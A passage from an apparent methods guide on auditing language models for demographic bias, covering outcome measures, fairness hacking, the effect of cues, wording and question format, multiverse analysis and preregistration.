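The mean absolute gap was 0.193 priority levels for religion, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. Averaging the sizes of the gaps kept opposite effects from cancelling. In English, the religious cue raised priority by 0.385 levels for a call about a man who left a backpack in a subway station and lowered it by 0.233 for a call about a man standing near a monument with a backpack. The signed average of these two gaps is +0.076, while their average size is 0.309.

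The drawback of a mean absolute gap is that it hides the direction of the bias. Guey and colleagues ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second most biased model, with a mean absolute gap of 0.221 over its 30 contrasts. More than half of that gap comes from the monument call, where the religious cue lowered the priority Claude assigned by 1.667 levels in English and 2.000 in Mandarin. Someone who saw only the ranking would probably guess that Claude gives police calls about Muslims higher priority. Guey and colleagues warn that a single bias score per model would hide such differences, and they break the scores down by religion, gender and race.

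The study reports no comparison of one neutral version with another, so it is hard to know how much of the mean absolute gap is noise. The six calls that described violence in progress had a mean absolute gap of only 0.015, but the models gave those calls almost the same priority every time, which left little random variation to measure. The other nine calls were ambiguous and had a mean absolute gap of 0.207.

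For eight contrasts, the paper gives both the gap and its standardised size, which allows a rough estimate of the average gap that chance alone would produce in the ambiguous calls. These contrasts imply standard deviations between about 0.2 and 0.7. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 30 independent runs per version, chance alone would produce a mean absolute gap of 0.10, half of the observed 0.207. The true figure may well be lower, because some models hardly varied and because both versions got the same randomly chosen opening and closing phrases. Chance is also a poor explanation for the 34 contrasts with gaps of at least half a level, since half a level is nearly four standard errors at that standard deviation.

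The floor also affects comparisons. For gender, the mean absolute gap was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, and Guey and colleagues concluded that Mandarin amplifies gender bias. More erratic answers in Mandarin would also raise the measure, but the signed gaps support their conclusion. When a caller reported being followed home, the models rated the female version 0.267 priority levels higher in English and 0.368 higher in Mandarin. For a neighbour with bruises, the gaps were 0.091 and 0.202.

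Guey and colleagues ran a t-test on each of the 330 contrasts and marked significance at 5%, 1% and 0.1%. They also ran 30 tests across all the models, one for each scenario in each language. They describe no correction for multiple testing in either set. If names and labels made no difference, chance could produce up to about 16 significant results among the 330 at the 5% level, though probably fewer, since the violent calls hardly varied.

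A Bonferroni correction for the 30 scenario tests would require p below 0.0017. The subway and monument effects pass, at p < 0.001. The English call about being followed home also passes, narrowly (p = 0.001); describing the follower as a Black man lowered its priority by 0.220 levels. The only significant increase for race, in the English call about a drunk man harassing people outside a bar, does not pass (p = 0.002). These p-values are probably too small, because they treat the 30 runs as independent although the researchers used settings meant to remove random variation.

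### How net bias can hide changes

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) used net bias to study 14 models on 100 everyday moral dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two options, and three annotators marked which one was better for the person described. The models first chose without any demographic information, then chose again with the person's gender and race conveyed by an explicit label ("direct"), a logic puzzle ("puzzled") or a first name ("named").

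The in-favour rate is the share of decisions that switched to the option better for the person, among those where the model had first chosen the worse one. The against rate is the share that switched to the worse option, among those where it had first chosen the better one. Net bias is the in-favour rate minus the against rate.

| Men, direct label | In favour | Against | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|
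| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 13.1% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.4% | 3.2% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 31.1% | 17.5% | +13.5 |

(The net figures come from unrounded rates.) Stating that the person is a man changed Llama's decisions about four times as often as Qwen's, although both models had a net bias near zero. Grok had the highest net bias in favour of men, but also one of the highest rates of switching against them.

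Llama's two rates are nearly equal, but one represents about twice as many switches as the other. Based on the margins of error, Llama appears to have first chosen the worse option for the person in roughly 260 of about 400 decisions, and the better one in roughly 135. The 13.3% rate therefore represents about 35 switches in favour of men, and the 13.1% rate about 18 against them.

The unequal denominators also bear on the paper's main finding. Averaged over models and groups, the against rate rose by 4.4 percentage points when the models had to solve a puzzle instead of reading a label, while the in-favour rate rose by only 0.9. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave fairly when a label makes the prompt look like a fairness test and less fairly when it doesn't. They argue that any general disturbance would have moved both rates together. But if solving a puzzle caused equal numbers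 of extra switches in both directions, Llama's against rate would rise about twice as much as its in-favour rate. That could explain part of the difference between 4.4 and 0.9, though probably not all of it. From a control experiment, they attribute most of the effect in the smaller open models to the extra reasoning that a puzzle requires.

Net bias also compares each group with a baseline that has no demographic information, so it does not directly measure whether the model treats two groups alike. When a puzzle replaced the label, average net bias fell from +2.8 to −0.9 for women and from +0.5 to −2.7 for men. Both groups did worse, but the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 2.3 points to 1.8. An auditor measuring harm to the person described would report a deterioration, while one measuring equal treatment of women and men would report almost no change.

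With names, the results became erratic. Averaged over eight groups, GPT-OSS-20B had a net bias of −1.8 with labels, +0.2 with puzzles and −27.1 with names. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were −1.7, −3.3 and +9.2. Shafiei and colleagues report that most models moved in the same direction as with puzzles, and net bias fell between labels and names in nine of the 14. But if rises and falls were equally likely, at least nine of 14 models would show a fall about a fifth of the time. The paper gives only the net figures for names, so a reader cannot tell whether GPT-OSS switched against people more often, in favour of them less often, or both. An auditor who uses net bias should report both rates and the number of decisions behind each.

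### Fairness hacking

When the measures disagree, an auditor can pick the one that gives the answer she wants. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023), which covers machine-learning systems in general, calls trying different measures on the same attribute *inter-metric* hacking. It also describes *intra-metric* hacking, in which she keeps the same measure but changes which attributes she tests, for example by dropping age and keeping gender.

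Meding and Hagendorff treat the intra-metric version as a form of p-hacking, or fishing for a significant result. They simulated a prediction system with 100 people and 1,000 randomly assigned yes-or-no attributes, so any apparent bias was due to chance. Some attributes still showed large gaps. An auditor could have chosen one of these to accuse the system, or an attribute with no gap to clear it. The usual remedies for multiple comparisons work in this case. Unlike in ordinary p-hacking, the hacker may want a non-significant result, as a company defending its product would.

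They also tried it on real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey of health-care use. They trained a simple model to predict how much health care people would use, and compared its predictions across 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, they looked at three measures in detail. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the model predicts will be heavy users, equal opportunity compares the share of each group's actual heavy users that it correctly identifies, and the error rate compares how often it is wrong for each group.

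| Measure for race | Difference | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Statistical parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

All three differences are significant before the Bonferroni correction, but only the difference in statistical parity remains significant afterwards. (According to the paper's text, the difference in error rate is the one that remains significant, but this contradicts the paper's intervals.) A company could misuse the correction by testing race alongside 133 attributes that nobody had asked about, correcting for all of them, and reporting that two of the three differences were not significant.

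Correcting for multiple comparisons does not stop inter-metric hacking, because the measures can truly differ. When Meding and Hagendorff compared 12 measures on the survey data, four pointed to bias against White people and eight to bias against Black people. For widowhood, two pointed one way and ten the other. In a separate simulation, they made the system 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for the other, but three of the 12 measures, including statistical parity, showed no significant bias. Statistical parity compares only the shares of positive predictions, which can be equal even when the system is wrong much more often about one group.

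In a well-known dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the two sides used different measures of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, and when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor generally cannot treat them equally on both measures.

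A name-substitution audit avoids that conflict because the résumés under each name are identical, which makes the groups equally qualified. But as the invented table shows, the auditor can still get almost any answer by choosing between averages and cut-offs, or between signed and absolute gaps.

### When another model scores the answers

An auditor who asks a model for free text, such as a reference letter, has to turn the text into a number before she can use any of these measures. If she uses another model to score the text, she has to choose that model and write its instructions, and each combination of model and instructions gives her another version of the outcome.

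Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects conclusions in social science. They had 18 models, under various prompts, label texts from 37 tasks that researchers had already labelled, for example by political ideology. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts and checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as the human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

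With GPT-4o as the labeller, the tests found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, compared with the 5% expected of a sound test. They missed 32% of real differences and got the direction of another 4% wrong. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a correct finding, the estimated difference was off by about 40% on average. Some of the apparent false positives may be real differences, because the researchers counted any difference that was not significant with human labels as no difference.

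Those error rates apply to a researcher who picks a model and a prompt in good faith. Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher who tried every combination could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. When there was a real difference, the researcher could hide it for 98.1% of hypotheses and reverse it for 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false positive about 70% of the time.

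These rates come from labelling tasks with models from 2024 and 2025, so they do not measure how often a bias audit with a current model would go wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, although the gains levelled off. Bias audits have an extra weakness because the texts given to the scoring model may include names. If the name "Lakisha" in a reference letter causes that model to score the letter as less warm, the auditor will blame the model that wrote it. She can prevent this by removing names and pronouns before scoring. She should also have people score a random sample of the texts without knowing the demographic group, and check whether the scoring model's errors differ between groups.

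Guey and colleagues kept this risk small by asking for a one-word answer. They used a second model only to interpret answers that did not exactly match one of the five priority levels.

### Why use more than one measure?

An auditor who reports only one measure can miss serious harm. The yes rate reflects lost interviews, while the mean gap reflects lower salary offers. If a model raises half the Black applicants by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the mean gap is zero, but half of them still lost a point because of their names. Only a measure such as the mean absolute gap or the flip rate would detect that. Meding and Hagendorff add that showing every measure can expose hidden moral assumptions. But they also warn that measures based on different ideas of fairness will contradict each other, and they suggest that auditors may do better to report only those they can justify.

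This is a good reason to calculate several measures, but the auditor doesn't have to give them equal weight as evidence. She can name one as primary before she collects any answers, base her main claim on it, and report the others whatever they show. Readers can then see any harm the primary measure missed, and they know she didn't choose that measure for its result. If two harms matter equally, she can name two primary measures and test each at the 2.5% significance level.

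The primary measure should match the decision that the model will inform. If an employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher, the measure should be the difference in yes rates at that cut-off. In the invented table, it would have shown Black applicants losing two interviews in ten résumés. If the claim is only that names change the answers, in either direction, the mean absolute gap is a reasonable choice, as long as the auditor tests it against the shuffled value instead of zero.

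## Choosing the cue, the wording and the question format

After choosing an outcome measure, an auditor has to decide how to signal the applicant's group in the prompt, how to word the question and what kind of answer to ask for. Many auditors make each of these choices once and never revisit it. Three studies from 2026 varied them and found that such choices can change how biased a model looks, and sometimes which group it seems to favour.

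### Four ways to signal race

Bertrand and Mullainathan signalled race with names, and many auditors of language models do the same. Others state the person's race or write the prompt in a dialect. Researchers usually pick one cue and use it to represent the whole group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*.

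They began with 501 questions that people might ask a chatbot: whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, and whether someone had treated them illegally. They recombined symptoms, jobs, legal scenarios and cities to build 14,440 prompts in which the user's race and gender should not affect the answer. Adding four kinds of cue brought the total to 14.8 million prompts, which they ran on LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. They also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The last two columns show how often each model guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

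| Cue | What signals that the user is Black | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A stored note about the user, such as "a Black male" | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | A stored note with a name such as Tyrone, from one of three published lists | 5–11% | 9–36% |
| Dialect | The question itself, translated into African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat between a Black American and a model | under 2% | under 1% |

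For each of the nine pairs of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues computed the ratio of Black to White outcomes under every cue. They classified each ratio as favouring Black users, favouring White users or showing parity, then compared it with the majority classification across cues. The classification from a single cue differed from the majority in 32.4% of cases for race (23 of 71) and 22.6% for gender (14 of 62). Dialect produced a different classification from the majority in six of the nine pairs and past conversations in five, while names rarely did.

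Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with one cue would misstate the direction of the difference in a quarter to a third of cases. That is too strong, because they also count a cue as disagreeing when it shows parity and the majority shows a small gap. Names also have extra influence on the majority, because each of the three name lists gets its own vote even though the lists shift the models' answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.99). Still, the rates of disagreement stayed the same when the researchers replaced the majority with an average that gives more weight to precise estimates.

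They also counted reversals, in which two cues give ratios on opposite sides of parity and their 95% intervals do not overlap. For race, eight of the nine pairs had at least one reversal. Eight cues allow 28 comparisons, so some reversals would occur by chance. If all eight cues had the same true ratio and equally wide intervals, the highest and lowest intervals would fail to overlap only about 10% of the time, so chance would produce a reversal in about one of the nine pairs.

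Most of the differences were small. GPT-5.2's ratios for legal advice ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, so Black users were about 4% less likely than White users to be told that the law supported them under one cue, and about 2% more likely under another. LLaMA's ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, which counts as a reversal only because the highest ratio is slightly above 1 before rounding.

Part of the explanation is that some cues barely register as racial. A model that guesses "Black" for 5% of the names on a list can hardly be reacting to race in the other 95%, at least not in any way that it can report. (Morla and colleagues found that models recognised the intended race from names almost perfectly, so recognition probably depends on the names and on how the auditor asks.)

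Cues also change the prompt in ways other than signaling the user's group. A past conversation lengthens it from about 42 words to between 180 and 290. Dialect changes the wording of the question itself, and the comparison is with the same question in standard English, which carries no cue. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps between Black and White users in OLMo2 than in either of the other models, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. OLMo2 was apparently responding to the grammar and vocabulary without connecting them to race.

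An auditor therefore can't treat a result for one cue as a result for the group. Names are a sensible cue for testing how a model screens résumés, because résumés have names on them. Dialect may matter more for a chatbot that gives medical advice. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would produce and reporting the result for each, along with the range, instead of one pooled figure.

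### Five ways to ask the same question

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) varied the wording while holding everything else fixed. Unlike a name-substitution audit, it asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 statements that express stereotypes, and scored each model by how often it said yes. The five wordings differed only slightly, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?"

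For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once across the five wordings. But models also change their answers when the wording stays the same, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Gan and colleagues measured this by running the identical prompt three times for 320 of the combinations, and the answer changed in 6.3% of them. Five wordings give an answer more chances to change than three repeats do, so they also computed the rate for every possible set of three wordings, which averaged 10.5%. About 60% of the changes across three wordings would therefore be expected even if the wording stayed the same.

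The remaining 4.25 percentage points are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 7.47 if the 320 combinations are treated as independent. Accounting for the fact that they come from only eight models widens it to −0.53 to 8.97, which includes zero. In some models, repeating the same prompt changed the answer more often than rewording it did.

The evidence is clearer for the overall scores. The share of stereotypes that a model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, depending on the model. Random changes at the average rate would produce a range of only about 2.4 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. A wording that makes a model slightly more likely to agree shifts many answers in the same direction.

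A name-substitution audit is partly protected against wording effects because both names get the same wording. A wording that raises every rating by half a point does not change the gap in ratings between them. That gap changes only if the wording affects one group's ratings more than the other's, which Gan and colleagues did not test. But if the auditor applies a cut-off, even a uniform shift can change the difference in pass rates, because it can move more applicants from one group than from the other across the cut-off.

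### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The question format changes what the model has to do, so its influence is less surprising. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 stereotypes into four kinds of task, modelled on existing bias tests. In one, the model completed a sentence or chose between two people. In another, it answered a question about a short scenario. In the third, it picked the more coherent continuation, and in the fourth, the more natural sentence. They tested eight models, and in nine of the 28 possible pairs, the model that looked more biased on one task looked less biased on another.

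Some of the nine pairs were near-ties, which can easily change order by chance. In five, the 95% intervals for the difference between the models lay on opposite sides of zero in the two tasks. GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 points less often than LLaMA-3 70B in the scenario task and 24 points more often when picking the more natural sentence. If the task made no difference, we would expect at most about 0.2 such pairs among the 28 by chance. The tasks may measure different things, since a model can pick a stereotyped sentence as more natural without treating it as true.

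In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) studied question format in a setting closer to a hiring audit. He wrote requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and varied the requester's name to signal one of four racial groups and one of two genders. Fourteen models judged the requests in three formats: rating one at a time from 1 to 5, ranking several by priority, or dividing $10,000 among several.

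| Group, compared with White claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.14) | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 higher (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.044 lower (−0.002 to 0.090) |
| Asian | 0.05 higher (0.005 to 0.09) | 0.067 lower (0.017 to 0.116) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Lukk concludes that the format changes the direction of bias, and suggests that this could explain why earlier audits disagreed, sometimes about the same model. He cites a 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 70B favored women when choosing from a list of candidates, but gave them lower salaries when judging candidates one by one.

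The evidence for the reversal in Lukk's own data is weak. Only Asian claimants have intervals that exclude zero in both formats, and those intervals imply p-values of about 0.03 for the rating and 0.01 for the ranking. With six contrasts in the table, a Bonferroni correction requires p below 0.0083, so the rating advantage for Asian claimants would not be significant and the ranking penalty would be borderline. The evidence that Black claimants have an advantage in ratings is much stronger, but an auditor who used only rankings would have missed it.

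The model rates requests one at a time but ranks several together. If the two formats give different results, an auditor can't tell whether the difference comes from giving a rank instead of a rating or from having other requests to compare. To separate the two, the auditor could ask the model to rate several requests in the same prompt.

Lukk did isolate the effect of another choice, which matters for anyone who shows a model several identical résumés at once. In his "transparent" prompts, the requests differed only in the names. In his "disguised" prompts, each name came with a different story, and he rotated the stories so that every group got each one equally often. When dividing money in prompts that varied race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time in transparent prompts but only 2% of the time in disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and other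 groups rose from $36 in transparent prompts to $121 in disguised ones.

Lukk infers that audits with identical texts understate bias, perhaps because models recognise the test. He also allows that equal treatment may be the right answer when requests differ only in name. The larger gap may also be explained by noise. The $121 is a mean absolute gap, which rises with random variation, and the amounts vary much more once the stories differ. Recomputing the gap with shuffled group labels would show how much of it is noise.

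### Running every defensible version

An auditor who picks one cue, one wording and one format may get a precise answer that another reasonable auditor would not get, however much data she collects. If she tries several and reports the one with the clearest result, she is taking a forking path. She can avoid both problems by running all the versions she could defend and reporting every result. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced this method, *multiverse analysis*, to psychology in 2016. They applied it to different ways of preparing an existing dataset. An auditor of a language model can also vary the experiment itself, because she can cheaply collect new answers for each version.

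She starts by listing the choices and the options she would be willing to defend for each:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | First name, explicit label, past conversation | 3 |
| Wording | Four phrasings of the hiring question | 4 |
| Format | Rate one applicant, say yes or no to one applicant, rank several | 3 |
| Refusals | Leave them out, or count them as the worst outcome | 2 |

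Crossing these choices gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions. She needs only 36 sets of answers from the model, because she can apply both refusal rules to the same answers. She computes the Black–White gap in all 72 versions. Rating points, yes rates and rank positions are on different scales, so she divides each gap by the standard deviation of its outcome.

The most useful display is a plot of all 72 gaps in order of size, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, the psychologists who wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, call this a *specification curve*. A table of the results by option helps too. Suppose the audit gives these invented figures, where a positive gap favours White applicants:

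| Format | Versions | Median gap, in standard deviations | Significantly favour White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 24 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Yes or no | 24 | 0.06 | 4 |
| Ranking | 24 | 0.21 | 19 |
| All | 72 | 0.07 | 24 |

The median of 0.07 describes none of the formats well. The model appears to disadvantage Black applicants mainly when it ranks people side by side, so an auditor who had tried only ratings would have cleared it. An employer who plans to use the model for ranking should know about this disadvantage.

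A researcher who can't run 36 sets of prompts can spread a fixed number of answers across the versions. Gan and colleagues compared ways of dividing 200 answers per model among 360 prompt templates to estimate the model's average score over all of them. When all 200 answers came from one randomly chosen template, the estimate was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 when the answers were scattered at random over the templates. Scattering is bound to do well on this test because the target is an average over those same templates. It also leaves too few answers per version to assess any single one well.

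### One model, 28 fairness scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, ran a large-scale multiverse analysis of fairness. They trained conventional prediction systems, rather than language models, on American census data to predict whether low-income people have public health insurance, and checked whether the predictions were equally good for different racial groups.

Their fairness score compares groups on how often the system correctly predicts coverage for people who have it and how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who don't. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups. It is 0 if the groups have identical rates and 1 if the gap is as large as possible.

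| Stage | Decisions | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether to leave out race, sex or both; which racial groups to drop | 4 × 5 |
| Preparation | Whether to rescale numbers; how to group ages; how to group incomes; how to code categories | 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 |
| Modelling | Type of model; how to split the data for training and testing | 4 × 4 |
| Cut-off | Which predictions count as "covered" | 3 |
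| Evaluation | Compare White people with everyone else, or all groups separately; drop some groups or keep them; which people to test on | 2 × 2 × 7 |

The options in the first four rows combine into 61,440 ways of building the system, and the last row gives 28 ways of evaluating each one. Simson and colleagues ran every combination, which produced 1,720,320 fairness scores.

Across the 61,440 systems, evaluated in one fixed way, the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The most influential decision was how to split the data into training and test sets, which few people would think of as a decision about fairness. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation by itself, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%. Varying one decision at a time would have missed that interaction. A random 1% of the systems was enough to identify the most important decisions, so this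 kind of analysis is possible on a smaller budget.

Evaluating each system in 28 ways gave the more disturbing result. For 94.51% of systems, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One system with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another, with the same predictions. A company could pick the second evaluation and advertise its system as fair, which is a form of fairness hacking.

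Much of this spread probably comes from tiny groups. When the evaluation compares all nine racial groups separately, the score is the gap between the best and worst groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. With only a handful of people in a group, the system can easily be right about all of them or none. The 0.9 spread therefore reflects noise, exaggerated by comparing extremes, as well as real disagreement between reasonable evaluations. Even so, a reader who sees only one of the 28 scores learns very little about the system.

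### Why the share of versions showing bias is not a p-value

In the invented hiring audit, 24 of the 72 versions significantly favoured White applicants. That share depends on which versions the auditor chose to include, so it isn't the probability that the model is biased. If she adds four more wordings of the rating question, the share falls, although the model hasn't changed.

Another tempting argument is that chance would produce 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 significant versions, so 24 must be overwhelming evidence. The expected number is right, but the versions are not independent. Two versions that differ only in how they treat refusals use almost the same answers. And if the model happens to like the name "Emily" for reasons that have nothing to do with race, every version that uses Emily will lean the same way. When versions are correlated, an unbiased model usually produces hardly any significant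 results and occasionally produces a great many:

| Correlation between versions | Chance of 12 or more significant | Chance of 24 or more significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | below one in a billion |
| 0.5 | about 8% | about 2% |
| 0.8 | about 9% | about 5% |

These figures count significant results in either direction and assume normally distributed noise with the same correlation between every pair of versions. At a correlation of 0.8, finding 24 significant versions is about as surprising as getting p = 0.05 on a single test.

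The auditor doesn't know the correlation, but she doesn't need to. Specification-curve analysis includes a joint test that takes it into account by shuffling the group labels. The test works as follows:

1. She chooses one summary of the 72 results in advance, such as the median gap or the number of versions that significantly favour White applicants.
2. For each résumé, she tosses a coin. On heads, she swaps the Black and White labels on that résumé's answers in all 72 versions at once.
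3. She recomputes the 72 gaps and the summary.
4. She repeats the second and third steps a few thousand times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

If race makes no difference, the race labels are arbitrary, and the real summary should look like the shuffled ones. Because each swap applies to every version, the shuffled results keep the correlations of the real ones. Tossing a separate coin for each version would destroy those correlations and make the p-value far too small. For the same reason, the labels on résumés that share a pair of names have to be swapped together.

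Suppose that 150 of 5,000 shuffles produce 24 or more versions that significantly favour White applicants. The joint p-value is then 150/5,000 = 0.03. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for the 72 versions. The result is evidence that the model treats the groups differently in at least some versions, but it does not identify which. A joint test can also miss a real effect. If the model favours White applicants in rankings and Black applicants in ratings by the same amount, the median gap may be close to zero, and a test based on the median will not detect either effect.

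### Good analyses among poor ones

Critics of multiverse analysis object that it weights every version equally, although some are better than others. Suppose an employer will use the model only to rank applicants, and all 24 ranking versions show a clear disadvantage for Black applicants while the other 48 versions show none. The median gap is then zero, and the model's developer can truthfully announce that two-thirds of all analyses showed no bias. That summary hides the 24 versions that matter to applicants. A developer who wanted such a summary could get it by adding poor versions, such as ones with cues too weak to signal race to the model.

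The objection is valid for careless multiverses. Simson and colleagues included options they strongly discourage, such as leaving small racial groups out of the evaluation, to show the effect of practices that exist. Their spread of 0.9 is good evidence of how far a dishonest evaluator could move a score, but much weaker evidence of how far two careful evaluators would disagree.

The remedy is to be strict about which versions to include. Simonsohn and colleagues include only analyses that are sensible tests of the question, statistically valid and not redundant. For each version, an auditor can ask whether she would have been content to publish it alone. A cue that the model recognises 2% of the time fails this check if her question is about race, and five near-identical wordings should count as one or two.

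Some options also address different questions. It is useful to know both whether a model responds to names and whether it responds to dialect, but averaging the two results would not show either. She should analyse such options separately and keep the multiverse for choices where she has no reason to prefer one option to another, such as the four phrasings of the hiring question.

The auditor can still choose one version as her primary test. If the employer will rank applicants by name, she can choose that version and use the others to show how far the result depends on her choices. Simson and colleagues warn against using a multiverse to search for the version with the best score. A reader can rule out such a search only if the auditor fixed both the list of versions and the primary test before she saw any answers.

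## Fixing the analysis before the data are collected

*Preregistration* lets readers check that an auditor chose her analysis before she saw the answers. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) defines it as registering the hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that time-stamps the entry, before the study starts. Researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures.

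The practice of fixing an analysis in advance comes from clinical trials. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for research on language technology and offered draft questions for researchers to answer in their plans. It is still rare in bias audits. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) is a plan for testing how language models treat Iraqi social groups. Alseelawi and Aljumaily say they know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models whose creators published their hypotheses, and the families of tests they would correct together, before running a model. They registered their own plan in October 2026 and had not yet tested any model.

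### What goes into the plan

Suppose an employer wants to use a model to screen applicants for customer-service jobs and will interview everyone rated 4 or 5. An auditor could register this plan:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Applicants with Black names and applicants with White names have different chances of an interview |
| Outcome measure | Share of ratings that are 4 or 5 |
| Reference group | White names |
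| Primary test | Black share minus White share, two-sided at 5%, by swapping the labels within name pairs 100,000 times from a stated random seed |
| Names | 40 pairs of one Black and one White name of the same gender, in an attached file |
| Résumés | 200 in an attached file, five per name pair, each submitted under both names |
| Prompt | The employer's own, attached word for word |
| Model | Provider, exact dated version and all settings |
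| Runs | Five per résumé and name, in random order, for a total of 2,000 |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Retry once, then count as no interview |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 2,000 runs, with no comparison of the groups before then; if the provider withdraws the version, start again on its successor |
| Family | The primary test stands alone; four secondary contrasts (mean rating, share rated 5, women's names, men's names) form a second family, corrected together |
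| Anything else | Exploratory |

The rule for handling refusals can determine whether an auditor finds a gap. Suppose the model refuses to rate 8% of applicants with Black names and 2% of those with White names, and gives 60% of the rest in each group a 4 or 5. If the auditor excludes refusals, there is no gap. If she counts them as no interview, the shares are 55.2% and 58.8%, a gap of 3.6 points.

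She should also calculate how small a difference her test can detect. Suppose a pilot suggests that the gap between the two names varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The standard error over 40 pairs is then 11/√40 = 1.7 points. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 5 points here. If a 3-point difference would matter to the employer, she needs about 105 pairs.

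Alseelawi and Aljumaily changed their design after a calculation like this. They plan to send matched requests about two social groups and see whether the model refuses one but answers the other. With 30 pairs, they could reliably detect only a split of about 91 to 9 among the pairs where the model refused just one request. They raised the number to 50, but even then they could reliably detect only a split of about 84 to 16. They also declined to register any hypothesis about the quality of the models' writing, because they had not yet written the scoring rules. An auditor who leaves the scoring open can choose it after seeing the answers. For open-ended text, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* measuring several aspects of a model's replies and specifying the measures beforehand.

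The analysis plan should also specify the random seeds and the number of random draws. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* calculated p-values by randomly flipping the signs of the differences 10,000 times, using one stream of random numbers for all comparisons. Adding a model changed the random numbers used for the other comparisons, and one corrected p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data had not changed. The paper then gave each comparison its own seed and used 200,000 flips. Random error matters most for small p-values that a correction multiplies. A p-value of 0.001 estimated from 10,000 flips has a standard error of about 0.0003, and multiplying both by 50 gives 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.016.

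### When to stop

An auditor can watch a model's answers arrive and test them after every batch. If she stops as soon as the difference is significant, she gives chance several opportunities to produce a finding. These are the false-positive rates for a single contrast when the batches are equal in size:

| Number of looks | False-positive rate if she tests at 5% each time | Threshold at each look that keeps the total at 5% |
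|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

If she never limits the number of looks, she will eventually get a significant result from any model, even a fair one. The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of runs. If she wants to be able to stop early, she can register the number of looks and use the threshold in the last column, known as Pocock's boundary. She may stop for lack of money or time, provided she has not seen how the groups compare.

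For their second study, the pain-management researchers saved their sample sizes and analysis script to a dated version history before data collection finished. They disclose that they looked at interim results while testing the script. The history is a useful record of every later change to the code, but it can't show that they made their choices before seeing any results.

### Vohra and Ravikiran's audit

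In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked whether Lukk's reversal for charitable aid also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. Lukk found an advantage for minority claimants in ratings but a penalty for some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran report that they fixed their primary test before collecting data, but they link to no public registration, so readers have to trust them on this.

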